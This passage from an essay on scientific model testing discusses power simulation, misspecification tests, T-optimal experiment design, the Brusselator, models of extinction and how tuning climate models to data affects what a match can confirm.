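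A weaker requirement is that, for each conditionally independent distribution, the false alarm rate eventually settles at or below $a$ as data accumulate. Many standard tests guarantee only this. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that even under this requirement, no test has power that approaches 100% against every alternative. But Sutherland also constructs a test whose power eventually exceeds $a$ against every alternative and approaches 100% wherever the dependence is stronger than a chosen threshold.

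We can reasonably assume that the tenth decimal place of a rain gauge reading doesn't encode an epidemic, and ruling out such cases makes tests possible again. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several assumptions that researchers use for this, for example that the distribution of cases changes smoothly with rainfall. These tests still often fail in practice, though seemingly for reasons other than hidden decimals. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) trace many false alarms in a widely used family of tests to errors in estimating how each of the two tested variables depends on the third. They also find that power depends heavily on how the test measures similarity between values of the third variable, a setting that earlier work had overlooked.

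Shah and Peters recommend a test whose assumptions are easy to judge. The tester predicts each village's cases from rainfall, subtracts the predictions from the actual counts, and checks whether the remainders are correlated between villages. This works if the predictions are good enough, but it can detect only an average correlation. If the villages' cases moved together in wet weeks and in opposite directions in dry weeks, the two effects could cancel out and the test would miss them.

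### Choosing a test means choosing errors

In the comments on Mayo's *Intro to Misspecification Testing* (2012), an anonymous reader objected that checks on a model have power in only a finite number of directions. Spanos agreed, but answered that a tester can eliminate infinitely many alternatives at a time by dividing all the alternatives into broad classes, such as "dependent" or "not normally distributed". The reader replied that grouping alternatives reduces the test's power to detect any one of them.

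Spanos is right that one test can count against infinitely many models. An epidemic model's passing a demanding test of week-to-week correlation is evidence against every mechanism that would have shifted this correlation substantially, including mechanisms nobody has thought of. But it doesn't rule out every "dependent" alternative, because some kinds of dependence would leave that correlation unchanged. The reader is also right about dilution, as the smooth test's falling power shows.

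Bickel and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the tester concentrates power on the few errors that matter most for the problem and keeps some for gross errors of other kinds. Spreading power evenly makes sense only for someone who cares equally about all errors, and modellers rarely do. A hospital planner would worry more about a model that gets the peak of an epidemic wrong than about one that misses a small fluctuation in daily counts. Someone who runs whatever test the software offers is also choosing which errors to look for, but unknowingly. Janssen therefore advises statisticians to find out which errors the tests in their software detect best.

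## How do you build a test that would catch the error you suspect?

A tester can simulate data from the model as it stands, simulate more data from a version of the system in which the suspected error is real, and look for a number that comes out differently in the two cases. None of this requires real data, so the tester can find out how good the test is before using it. The procedure has six steps:

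1. Name the error, and decide how large it would have to be to matter.
2. Write a version of the system that contains whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong.
3. Choose a test statistic that should behave differently with and without the error.
4. Simulate many data sets from both versions, each as large as the real one, and compute the statistic for every data set.
5. Set the threshold so that the original model crosses it in only a small share of its simulations, such as 5%.
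6. Count how often the version with the error crosses it, and report both rates before looking at the real data.

### A worked example

Suppose a model treats 100 daily measurements as independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone suspects that part of each day's value carries over to the next day. A version of the system with this carry-over is

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e_t$$

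where $e_t$ is a fresh draw from the same bell curve and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values. The square root keeps the overall spread at 1, so the two versions differ only in whether neighbours are related. Say that a correlation of 0.3 would be large enough to matter.

The natural statistic is the correlation between each value and the next:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{99} x_t\,x_{t+1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{100} x_t^2}$$

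If the values are independent, $r$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold is about 0.16. If the true correlation is 0.3, $r$ varies around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.095, and the power is

$$P\left(Z > \frac{0.1645 - 0.3}{0.095}\right) = P(Z > -1.42) \approx 0.92$$

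Few complex models allow such formulas, but simulation gives nearly the same numbers. The tester simulates 4,000 independent series, calculates $r$ for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 200 of them exceed. The tester then simulates 4,000 series with carry-over. The fraction of these with $r$ above the threshold estimates the power to within about one percentage point.

The table gives the approximate power for other cases, always with a false alarm rate of 5%.

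| True correlation between neighbours | 50 values | 100 values | 400 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Now suppose the real series has $r = 0.05$, so the model passes. If the true correlation were 0.3, $r$ would have been higher than 0.05 in 99.6% of series. The claim that the correlation is below 0.3 therefore has a severity of 0.996, but the claim that it is below 0.1 has a severity of only 0.69.

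A modeller who compared histograms would have had little chance of finding this error, because shuffling the 100 values destroys any carry-over but leaves the histogram unchanged. Shuffling does change the correlation between neighbours, $r$. The tester can therefore shuffle the real series thousands of times and set the threshold at the value of $r$ that only 5% of the shuffled series exceed. This method doesn't assume a bell curve.

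Like any test, the neighbour correlation misses some errors. If each day's value has a correlation of 0.3 with the value a week earlier but none with the value the day before, the test flags an error only about 7% of the time.

When both versions are fully specified, the best statistic is the ratio of their likelihoods. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same false alarm rate has higher power. In this example the ratio depends almost entirely on the two sums in the formula for $r$. For many simulation models nobody can calculate the likelihood, but the tester can try several statistics on simulated data and keep the one that detects the error most often. This search doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because the tester has not yet used the real data.

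Choosing the statistic after looking at the real data, as King and colleagues did with the Ebola counts, raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone with enough data can use half of it to look for possible errors and the other half to test for them, though halving a series of 100 values would lower the power to detect a correlation of 0.3 from 92% to 69%. Shalizi also recommends deciding what to measure, and why, before running a large batch of simulations, because otherwise a modeller can use a lot of time and computing power to get an ambiguous result.

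### Checking the statistical assumptions

Statisticians call the testing of assumptions such as independence misspecification testing, and Mayo and Spanos set out their approach to it in 2004. *Intro to Misspecification Testing* illustrates it with an equation that Spanos fitted to the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989:

$$\text{population in millions} = 167.115 + 1.907\,x$$

Mayo doesn't say at first what $x$ is. The line accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the population, and the p-values for its coefficients are zero to three decimal places. But any two quantities that climb steadily for 35 years will lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated.

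The p-values are reliable only if five assumptions hold. The population at each $x$ must follow a bell curve, its mean must change linearly with $x$, and its spread must be the same for every $x$. The years must be independent of each other once $x$ is taken into account, and the intercept, slope and spread must stay constant over time. A close fit is not evidence that the last two assumptions hold.

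Mayo and Spanos sort the possible faults into three categories: distribution, dependence and heterogeneity (probabilities that change over time). A tester could check the distribution with a histogram of the distances from the line, dependence with the correlation between neighbouring years (with 35 values the threshold is about 0.28), and heterogeneity with a comparison of early and late years. Plots of the raw data help the tester decide where to look first.

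Spanos aims to keep the actual error rates close to the stated ones. If the 100 daily values have a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours, their average varies about 36% more than it would if they were independent. A test of whether the mean is zero would then have an actual false alarm rate of about 15%, rather than the stated 5%.

In the comments on Mayo's post, Hennig objected that the bell curve is known to be false in this example, because a population is a whole number and cannot be negative. Spanos answered that the assumptions only need to be close enough to the truth for the error rates to be right. Hennig largely accepted this, but added that whether they are close enough depends on how the model is used. Rounding to whole numbers hardly affects an average, but the wrong distribution could make an estimate of how often extreme values occur badly wrong.

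An anonymous reader raised a more practical difficulty. If a researcher tests whether two groups have equal variances and uses the result to choose between two versions of a t-test, the false alarm rate of the whole routine is no longer the one stated for the t-test. Spanos replied that this objection treats a failed assumption as grounds for adopting one particular alternative, a step he also rejects. The reader is right about researchers who switch tests automatically, as the reader says many textbooks tell them to do. But these researchers can measure the effect on the false alarm rate by simulating the whole routine, including the preliminary test. Skipping the check is no safer, since undetected dependence alone can triple the false alarm rate.

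### Predictive checks

The comparison of Ebola counts with 500 simulated epidemics and the Bayesian check that Gelman and Shalizi recommend are both predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. A modeller could fit a bell curve to the 100 daily values and simulate series of independent values from it. If the real series has a neighbour correlation of 0.3, only about one simulated series in 700 will have a correlation as high. Comparing averages would have taught the modeller nothing, because fitting sets the model's mean equal to the real average, which therefore falls in the middle of the simulated averages whatever else is wrong with the model.

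A modeller with no particular statistic in mind can hide a plot of the real data among 19 plots of simulated data and ask a colleague who has not seen the data to pick the odd one out. If the model is right, the colleague has a one in twenty chance of picking the real plot. This helps guard against mistaking random variation for a meaningful pattern.

A predictive check is easier to run than the full procedure because it doesn't require simulating a version of the system that contains the suspected error. Without that simulation, however, the check gives no estimate of power. If the real data look ordinary among the model's simulations, the modeller still has to simulate the suspected error to learn whether the check could have detected it.

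Estimating the noise from the data being checked can weaken the check. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test*, study this with Gaussian processes, a flexible Bayesian method for fitting curves. In one simulation they shifted three of 40 observations, and the estimated noise variance rose to almost four times its true value. Data simulated with that much noise are so scattered that the three shifted observations no longer stand out. De Boi and Van Soom therefore recommend measuring the noise separately, for instance by repeating measurements under the same conditions.

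### Two mechanisms that both fit

The neighbour test can raise an alarm even when values don't carry over from day to day. If the values are independent but their mean rises steadily by 2.3 standard deviations over the 100 days, neighbouring values will also have a correlation of about 0.3. This is why Mayo considers it illegitimate to infer one specific alternative from a misspecification test.

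To separate such explanations, Shalizi recommends looking for differential signatures, which are quantities for which rival mechanisms predict different values. A good one here is the average of the last 50 values minus the average of the first 50. The rising mean makes this difference about 1.1 standard deviations, while carry-over makes it zero, give or take about 0.3. Shalizi suspects that looking for these signatures is the most neglected part of scientific method in the study of complex systems. Researchers often present a new mechanism as the explanation of a phenomenon when they have shown only that it is a possible one, and they very rarely examine how its predictions differ from those of earlier proposals.

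Someone who can run experiments can also choose the conditions that make the difference between the rivals as large as possible. The statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion for this in 1975, which statisticians now call T-optimality. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, describe how it works. The experimenter assumes that one model, $\eta_1$, is true, adjusts the rival, $\eta_2$, until it comes as close as possible, and calculates how far it still misses:

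$$T = \min_{\theta_2} \sum_i w_i\,\big[\eta_1(x_i) - \eta_2(x_i, \theta_2)\big]^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a measurement condition, such as a temperature or a dose, $w_i$ is the share of measurements taken at $x_i$, and $\theta_2$ is the rival model's parameters. The best design is the choice of conditions and shares that makes $T$ largest.

Suppose the true curve is $y = x^2$, the rival is a straight line, and $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The table compares four ways of dividing the measurements between the two ends and the centre.

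| Share at $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$ | Best straight line | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% | $y = 1$ | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | $y = 0.9$ | 0.09 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | $y = 0.67$ | 0.22 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | $y = 0.5$ | 0.25 |

No other design beats 0.25. The example also shows why the rival has to be refitted. The line $y = 0.5$ misses the true curve by 0.5 at both ends, but if all the data came from the ends, refitting would move the line up to $y = 1$, where it fits perfectly. If the curve rises by one standard deviation of the noise between the centre and the ends, a test for curvature needs about 35 measurements to reach 90% power under the best design. It needs about 95 if only a tenth of them are at the centre, and no number is enough if all of them are at the ends.

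De Boi and Van Soom simulated a similar case with 40 measurements and a general test of the misfit left after fitting a line. With all the measurements at the ends, the test rejected the line 5% of the time for every curvature they tried, up to 200 times the standard deviation of the noise. When they moved four measurements to the centre, it detected a curvature of only 2.5 times that standard deviation 68% of the time. The general test spreads its power over 38 directions. A test for curvature alone would have detected the same error more than 99% of the time with the same 40 measurements.

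If a line really is straight, measuring only at its ends is the best way to estimate its slope, but those measurements can't show whether it curves in between. An experiment can therefore be ideal for estimating a model's parameters but useless for testing the model. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats these as distinct but related aims in designing experiments for biological models built from differential equations.

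De Boi and Van Soom found a related conflict when they looked for a narrow bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Experimenters often take their next measurement where the model's predictions are most uncertain, but on average this raised the power to detect the bump only from 48% to 51%. The power rose to 72% when they chose the measurement that would raise it most. This advantage shrank only slightly when the assumed noise or smoothness of the curve was wrong by a factor of two.

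The gain can also be large when the rivals are harder to tell apart by eye. Dette and colleagues compared two designs that use 48 measurements to distinguish a straight line from a cubic curve. For the strongest curve they simulated, four evenly spaced groups of 12 gave a power of 64%. Putting 8 measurements at each end and 16 halfway between each end and the centre gave 90%.

A drawback of T-optimality is that the experimenter must assume one of the models is true, often with particular parameter values, to design the experiment that tests it. The best design for separating two models can also fail to reveal that both are wrong. For example, if a line and a quadratic are compared using measurements only at −1, 0 and 1, some quadratic will pass exactly through the three averages, whatever they are. Taking some measurements at other points is usually worth the small loss of power.

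In a system that changes over time, the experimenter can choose a sequence of inputs instead of a fixed set of conditions. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) proposes choosing inputs that steer the system into states where the candidate models make clearly different predictions. Sometimes a single disturbance is enough to tell the models apart, as with the chemical mixtures that form spiral waves.

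### The Brusselator and the hot wire

The best known of these mixtures is the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reagent, and the Brusselator was an early model of it from Ilya Prigogine's group in Brussels. In its simplest form, without the spread of chemicals through the dish, the model describes how the concentrations $x$ and $y$ of two chemicals change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A + x^2y - (B+1)x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = Bx - x^2y$$

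$A$ and $B$ are the concentrations of ingredients that the experimenter keeps constant. In the uniform state, $x = A$ and $y = B/A$, and nothing changes. This state is stable if $B$ is less than $1 + A^2$, meaning that small disturbances die away. If $B$ is greater, they grow.

The Brusselator's spirals could form only in an unstable mixture. The model and its rivals agreed about unstable mixtures, so a test to distinguish them had to disturb a stable one. According to the Brusselator, the stable mixture should settle down again. In an excitable mixture, a small disturbance fades, but a large enough one sets off a wave that can travel a long way before the mixture returns to rest.

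Spirals formed after the hot wire disturbed the reagent. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* traces the observation to a 1972 *Science* article by the biologist Arthur Winfree, and calls the point "surprisingly under-appreciated". The test also needed the untouched reagent, which stayed uniform. If it had formed spirals too, the mixture might simply have been unstable, and the result would not have been evidence against the Brusselator.

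No choice of $A$ and $B$ would have given both results. Raising $B$ above $1 + A^2$ would have allowed spirals, but then they should also have appeared in the untouched dish. Shalizi remarks that because the failure was qualitative, it was, if anything, more urgent to discard the Brusselator. By contrast, a model that gets the speed of a wave slightly wrong may only need a better estimate of some reaction rate.

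### Competing explanations of extinction

Palaeontologists can't experiment on the history of life, so they have to find differential signatures in the fossils they have. In *Models of Extinction*, Newman and Palmer compare several models meant to explain why small extinctions are common and large ones rare. In the fossil record of marine animals, the probability that an extinction has size $s$ falls roughly as $s^{-\tau}$, with $\tau$ about 2, although the data also fit other kinds of curve. The lifetimes of genera (groups of related species) seem to follow a similar rule with an exponent of about 1.7.

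| Main cause of extinction in the model | Exponent for extinction sizes | Exponent for lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving species disturb their neighbours | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Species depend on links to other species | 2.05 ± 0.06 | not given |
| Species lose their prey | 1.97 ± 0.05 | not given |
| Environmental stress | 2.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 |
| Shocks from other extinctions | 1.9 ± 0.1 | about 2 |
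| Fitter forms replace older ones | 2 | 1 |
| *Fossil record* | *2.0 ± 0.2* | *1.7 ± 0.3* |

The sizes of extinctions are evidence against the model in the first row, but the other models all match them about equally well. Newman and Palmer conclude that we cannot tell from such quantities alone which mechanism is right, or even whether most extinctions have biological or environmental causes.

In Newman's environmental stress model, each species has a certain tolerance for stress and dies out when the stress exceeds it. Newman tried versions in which extinctions spread to neighbouring species, evolution was gradual, or several kinds of stress acted at once, and the exponent for extinction sizes hardly changed. Shalizi counts this robustness as a strength, because a result that survives changes in doubtful assumptions is less likely to depend on a mistake in one of them. But it also prevents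 us from using the exponent to find out which version is right. For that, we need a prediction that changes with the mechanism, so that its success or failure is evidence about whether the mechanism exists.

The models differ more in the lifetimes they predict for genera, but the exponent measured from fossils is too uncertain to be of much use. Newman and Palmer say that any exponent from about 1.2 to 2.2 is defensible, depending on which very long and very short lifetimes one leaves out. An exponent of 1 lies outside even this range, which is some evidence against the models that predict it. An exponent of 1.5 would not single out any of the models, because it also arises if the number of species in a genus goes up and down at random until it reaches zero.

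Newman's model also makes a more distinctive prediction, that a series of smaller "aftershock" extinctions will follow a large one. New species fill the space left by a mass extinction, and unusually many of them tolerate stress poorly because no recent stress has weeded them out. The next few moderate stresses therefore kill more species than they normally would. Models in which extinctions spread from species to species behave quite differently, so looking for aftershocks could in principle distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

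When Newman and Palmer wrote their review, nobody had made a serious effort to look for aftershocks, and they doubted that the data were good enough. Palaeontologists usually date an extinction only to the nearest geological stage, and a stage lasts 7.3 million years on average. Gaps in the fossil record also make some species seem to disappear long before they did. Newman's model replaces extinct species instantly, but in a version where recovery takes time, the aftershocks are less distinct. Failing to find them might therefore only mean that life recovered slowly.

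Simulation could show whether it is worth searching the fossil record for aftershocks. A palaeontologist could generate extinction histories from Newman's model and from one of its rivals, blur the dates and delete fossils to imitate the real record, and count how often a statistic for aftershocks distinguishes the two models. If it rarely did, even when simulated recovery was instant, the absence of aftershocks from the real record would be no evidence against Newman's model.

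Even a perfect fossil record might not be enough to distinguish Newman's model from the one by Susanna Manrubia and Maya Paczuski. The two have nearly the same mathematics. In both, a shock hits every species at once and the weakest die out. Newman attributes the shocks to the environment, while Manrubia and Paczuski attribute them to the extinction of other species. To decide between them, palaeontologists need evidence about the shocks themselves, such as traces of a meteor impact or a fall in sea level at the time of an extinction.

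## Does a match count if the model was tuned to the same data?

A match to the data used for tuning can support a claim, but only if tuning would probably not have produced the match had the claim been false. A modeller who keeps adjusting parameters will usually get a fit eventually, so the fit by itself seems to prove nothing. Data used for fitting can still be informative, though. King and colleagues estimated Ebola's $R_0$ from case counts, and such an estimate isn't worthless just because it came from the data.

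### Unused data only

The philosopher John Worrall holds that data support a theory only if the theory implies them and nobody used them to construct it. Philosophers call this requirement use-novelty. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, illustrates its appeal with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Within a day, 19 callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports. Their claims fitted the known facts, but by then anybody could have made them.

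Worrall's rule concerns how people used the data, not when they learned of them. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions before Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy, but the discrepancy still counted as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. It would not have supported a version of Newton's theory with an extra parameter fitted to Mercury's orbit.

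Data can also shape a model without anyone fitting a parameter to them. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that the physicist Augustin Fresnel would not have considered any wave theory of light that gave the wrong pattern at a straight edge, so any theory he published was almost certain to match the observed pattern, even if the theory was badly wrong. By this reasoning, a team that discards every version of a model that fails to reproduce some fact has also used that fact in building the model.

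### Passing and passing wrongly

Mayo agrees that the callers' claims were worthless, but objects that the investigators also worked backwards from the evidence. They found an identification number on a mangled piece of truck chassis and traced it to the man who had rented the van. Their hypothesis was bound to fit the number because they had used the number to form it, but they would have been very unlikely to trace the number to him if someone else had rented the van.

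Worrall and Giere argue that a hypothesis built to fit the data will pass "no matter what". Mayo points out that this can mean "whatever the data turn out to be" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true", and that only the second would make the test worthless. Suppose pollsters ask about 1,100 people whether they approve of the president, 45% say yes, and the pollsters report that 42–48% of the country approves. They built this range around the sample result, so it always fits the sample. But only about 5% of such ranges miss the true figure, so the claim passes with a severity of about 0.95. If a pollster instead reports majority approval whatever the sample shows, that claim also passes every time, including when the true figure is 30%.

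Scientists sometimes have to use data twice to check whether the data are reliable. Two sets of photographs from the 1919 eclipse gave deflections of 1.98 and 1.61 seconds of arc, near Einstein's prediction of 1.75. A third set, from another telescope, gave a value close to the Newtonian prediction of 0.87. The astronomers discarded the third set, arguing from the photographs themselves that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. Worrall's rule seems to forbid this, and John Earman and Clark Glymour later criticised the decision, but Mayo defends it. The stars were out of focus on these plates, and the astronomers noted this the night after the eclipse, before they had the comparison plates needed to measure any deflection. Without knowing how far the focus had changed, they could not calculate a usable margin of error.

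Mayo also argues that novel evidence can come from a poor test, but her example is less convincing. Before the eclipse results, the physicist Oliver Lodge promised that if light bent as Einstein predicted, he would save Newton's theory by giving suitable properties to the ether, a medium once thought to carry light. He did, but his explanation needed a different constant for each phenomenon, so he seems to have used the data. A trivial forecast, such as one that weekly cases will not exceed the country's population, is a clearer example.

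### The Bayesian case for using data twice

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, quote several climate scientists who say that data used for tuning cannot also increase confidence in a model. They reply that, by Bayesian standards, using data for both purposes is entirely proper. Their example is a straight line with random scatter,

$$y(t) = \alpha t + \beta + \text{noise}$$

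where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 possible lines. Tuning means finding the lines that make the data most probable. For a Bayesian, that is also how data confirm one line relative to another, so a single calculation does both jobs.

Worrall accepts something close to this. In a passage that Steele and Werndl quote, he allows that data can support the specific version of a theory built from those data, provided the general theory is already accepted. He denies that the same data support the general theory.

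Steele and Werndl argue that the same data can be used both to tune a model and to support it. Suppose one theory holds that $y = \alpha t + \beta$ and a rival holds that $y = \alpha t^2 + \beta$, with the same 16 choices of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Measurements at $t = 1$, 2 and 3 give 3, 5 and 7, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best line, $y = 2t + 1$, fits exactly, while the best version of the rival predicts 2, 5 and 10. A Bayesian who considers all 16 versions of each theory equally probable beforehand compares the theories by their average likelihoods. The average is about 250 times higher for the straight lines, so the three measurements select one line and also favour straight lines over these curves.

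As in the drug trial, the averaging penalises flexibility. If the first theory allowed 1,600 lines and the extra ones all fitted badly, its advantage would shrink to about 2.5. The problem of unlisted rivals also remains, and Steele and Werndl concede that strong claims of confirmation for climate models may be unwarranted because of it.

Classical statistics does not forbid double use either. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) describes a case in which an ordinary hypothesis test uses the same data to tune a model and to confirm it. This can work because tuning cannot always make a model fit. A straight line can always pass through two points, but it may miss many of twenty. The SEIR model, for instance, failed King and colleagues' test on the same counts from Guinea and Liberia that they had fitted it to.

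Mayo's approach is the most practical for a complex model because a tester can carry it out by simulation. The tester generates many data sets from a system that contains the suspected error, tunes the model to each one exactly as the modeller did, and counts how often the model fits as well as it fitted the real data. If it nearly always fits that well, its fit to the real data is no evidence that the error is absent.

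### Offsetting errors in climate models

The world has warmed by about 1°C since the beginning of the industrial era, and people often judge climate models by whether they reproduce this. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, give an approximate formula for the warming in a model:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

The forcing $F$ is the change in the planet's energy balance that drives the warming, in watts per square metre. The number $\kappa$ describes how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. The feedback $\lambda$ is negative and describes how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. The closer $\lambda$ is to zero, the higher the model's climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Greenhouse gases increase the forcing by a fairly well-known amount, while aerosols, tiny particles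 that come largely from pollution, reduce it by a poorly known amount.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared the forcing used across a wide range of twentieth-century climate simulations. The total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Model sensitivities at the time differed by slightly more than a factor of two, but the differences in forcing partly offset this. As a result, the models agreed on past warming much better than expected from their sensitivities.

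Two invented models show how this can happen. Both have $\kappa = 0.8$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback $\lambda$ | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles | 4.6°C | 2.3°C |
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Total forcing so far | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Warming so far | 0.9°C | 0.9°C |
| Further warming from 3.2 more units of greenhouse forcing | 2.0°C | 1.3°C |

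The past warming determines only the ratio of $F$ to $\kappa - \lambda$, much as river flow determined only the product of the soil's depth and its empty space. Both models match the past perfectly, but A predicts 50% more warming in a future where greenhouse gases increase and aerosols do not.

Hourdin and colleagues say Kiehl's result could suggest that some groups tuned their models to the temperature record, deliberately or not, but they note that others have explained it differently and that the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, also see fewer signs of deliberate compensation in later simulations. But models can still have offsetting errors. Winton (2020) found that CM4.0, a model from a US government laboratory, was probably too sensitive, and that its excessive response to aerosols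 and changes in land use had hidden this until recent decades.

A simple estimate based on past warming had put CM4.0's sensitivity much too low. Methods that used the timing of the warming in detail revealed the error. Mauritsen and Roeckner show why timing helps with a simplified model whose sensitivity is 7°C. With ordinary aerosol cooling, it warmed about half a degree too much. When they increased the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre, the total warming was right, but the model was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two can cancel over the whole period but not in every decade. A model tuned to the total warming can therefore still fail a test of its timing, even though both come from the same temperature record.

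Studies that look for the effects of particular causes of warming use a similar division. According to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN climate panel, they scale each simulated pattern of response up or down until it best matches observations. The size of the response then no longer tests the model, but an error in the model's sensitivity should not affect the result as long as the pattern across space and time is right.

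### What modelling groups tune

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said that they adjusted parameters. Most of them (70%) called the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere a decisive target. An error of one watt per square metre in this balance typically changes a model's global temperature by 0.5–1.5°C. Centres most often adjusted cloud parameters, because these are very uncertain and have a large effect on the balance. Modellers still do much of this work by hand. According to *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), hand tuning gives them little or no idea how uncertain the chosen values are.

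The centres disagreed about using twentieth-century warming as a tuning target. For 35% it was a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, about half the groups leave such trends out of their tuning so that they can test the model with them. The blog was replying to an article in which the climate scientist Isaac Held said that all models have been tuned to the warming record.

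Both could be partly right, because a group can steer a model towards the record without fitting anything to it. Hourdin and colleagues mention groups that stop changing a sensitive parameter once the match is good, or leave out a process that would spoil it. Mauritsen and Roeckner give an example from their own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, which long saw no need to add the effects of aerosols on clouds because its model's past warming already looked reasonable. Giere had this kind of influence in mind.

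The institute later tuned to the record openly. After its programmers corrected several errors, the model's sensitivity doubled to about 7°C, and it would have warmed far too much. The team aimed for a sensitivity of about 3°C, mainly by making shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air, and the finished model reproduced the observed warming very well. This match is evidence that the tuning worked, but much weaker evidence that the model's clouds respond to warming as real clouds do, since the team didn't constrain each cloud process separately.

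Undisclosed tuning can mislead anyone who ranks models by their fit. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) gives more weight to models that agree better with historical observations. If the weights depend on total warming, a model with two errors that cancel can get as much weight as a model with neither error.

### Held-out data

A modeller can set some data aside before tuning and use them only for testing. This helps detect overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance features of the tuning data. For example, a curve with ten parameters can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and then miss the eleventh badly. In cross-validation, the modeller repeats the test, holding out a different part of the data each time. Steele and Werndl think this method supports part of the intuition that tuning and testing need separate data.

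*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for climate models that reserves all observations after 2015 for testing. The standard historical simulations for the previous generation of models end in 2014, so their developers could not have tuned to the later data. Models must also simulate three ancient climates, including that of the last ice age. In a further test, machine-learned models train on the historical part of another climate model's simulation and then predict its future. Such models can easily match present-day statistics using shortcuts that stop working when emissions change.

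Watson-Parris and colleagues consider agreement with the recent data necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy forecast, because the record is short and strongly affected by natural variation. Suppose greenhouse forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre in a decade while aerosols stay the same, and model A warms by 0.25°C and model B by 0.17°C. Natural variation alone typically changes a model's warming over a century by about 0.1°C in either direction, so the decade's global average would be a poor way to tell the models apart. The benchmark also uses rainfall, sea ice and other measurements, which may separate them better.

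Held-out data cannot reveal an error that affects the tuning data in the same way. If the thermometer at the water plant always reads two degrees too low, a model tuned to half the readings will predict the other half well and still be two degrees wrong about the water. Likewise, if aerosol cooling had kept growing in proportion to greenhouse warming, models A and B would have matched the held-out decade equally well. Holding out data from conditions where the suspected error would behave differently is therefore better than splitting the data at random.

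The modeller also has to avoid using the held-out data to adjust the model. Anyone who sees a poor result on those data, changes the model and tests it again has begun to tune to them. Developers of future climate models will be able to tune to the years after 2015, so those years will lose some of their value as a test.

### Selective reporting and preregistration

Researchers can also produce a match without changing the model, by making many comparisons and reporting only the ones that match. To discourage this, some preregister their studies by publishing a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses. Daniël Lakens and colleagues argued in 2024 that preregistration helps readers judge how severe a test was, because they can compare the plan with the report.

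Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, objects that this does not hold for severity as Popper measured it:

$$\frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. If a result is certain under the hypothesis and has a probability of 5% given background knowledge alone, the ratio is 20, whether the researcher planned the comparison or picked it from many. Rubin is right about the formula. But Popper relied on other scientists to correct a researcher's bias, and they can do this better if they know which results the researcher left out.

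Rubin's second objection concerns Mayo's kind of severity. Supporters of preregistration usually let researchers depart from the plan for good reasons, such as a failed statistical assumption. If the data prompt the change, Rubin argues, nobody knows how many other changes different data would have prompted, so nobody knows the false alarm rate. If the planned analysis and one alternative were the only possibilities, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could be at most 10%. With an unknown number of alternatives, there is no such limit. The objection shows that a flexible plan does not give readers an exact severity, but the plan can still be useful because readers can see what changed and ask for the result of the original analysis.

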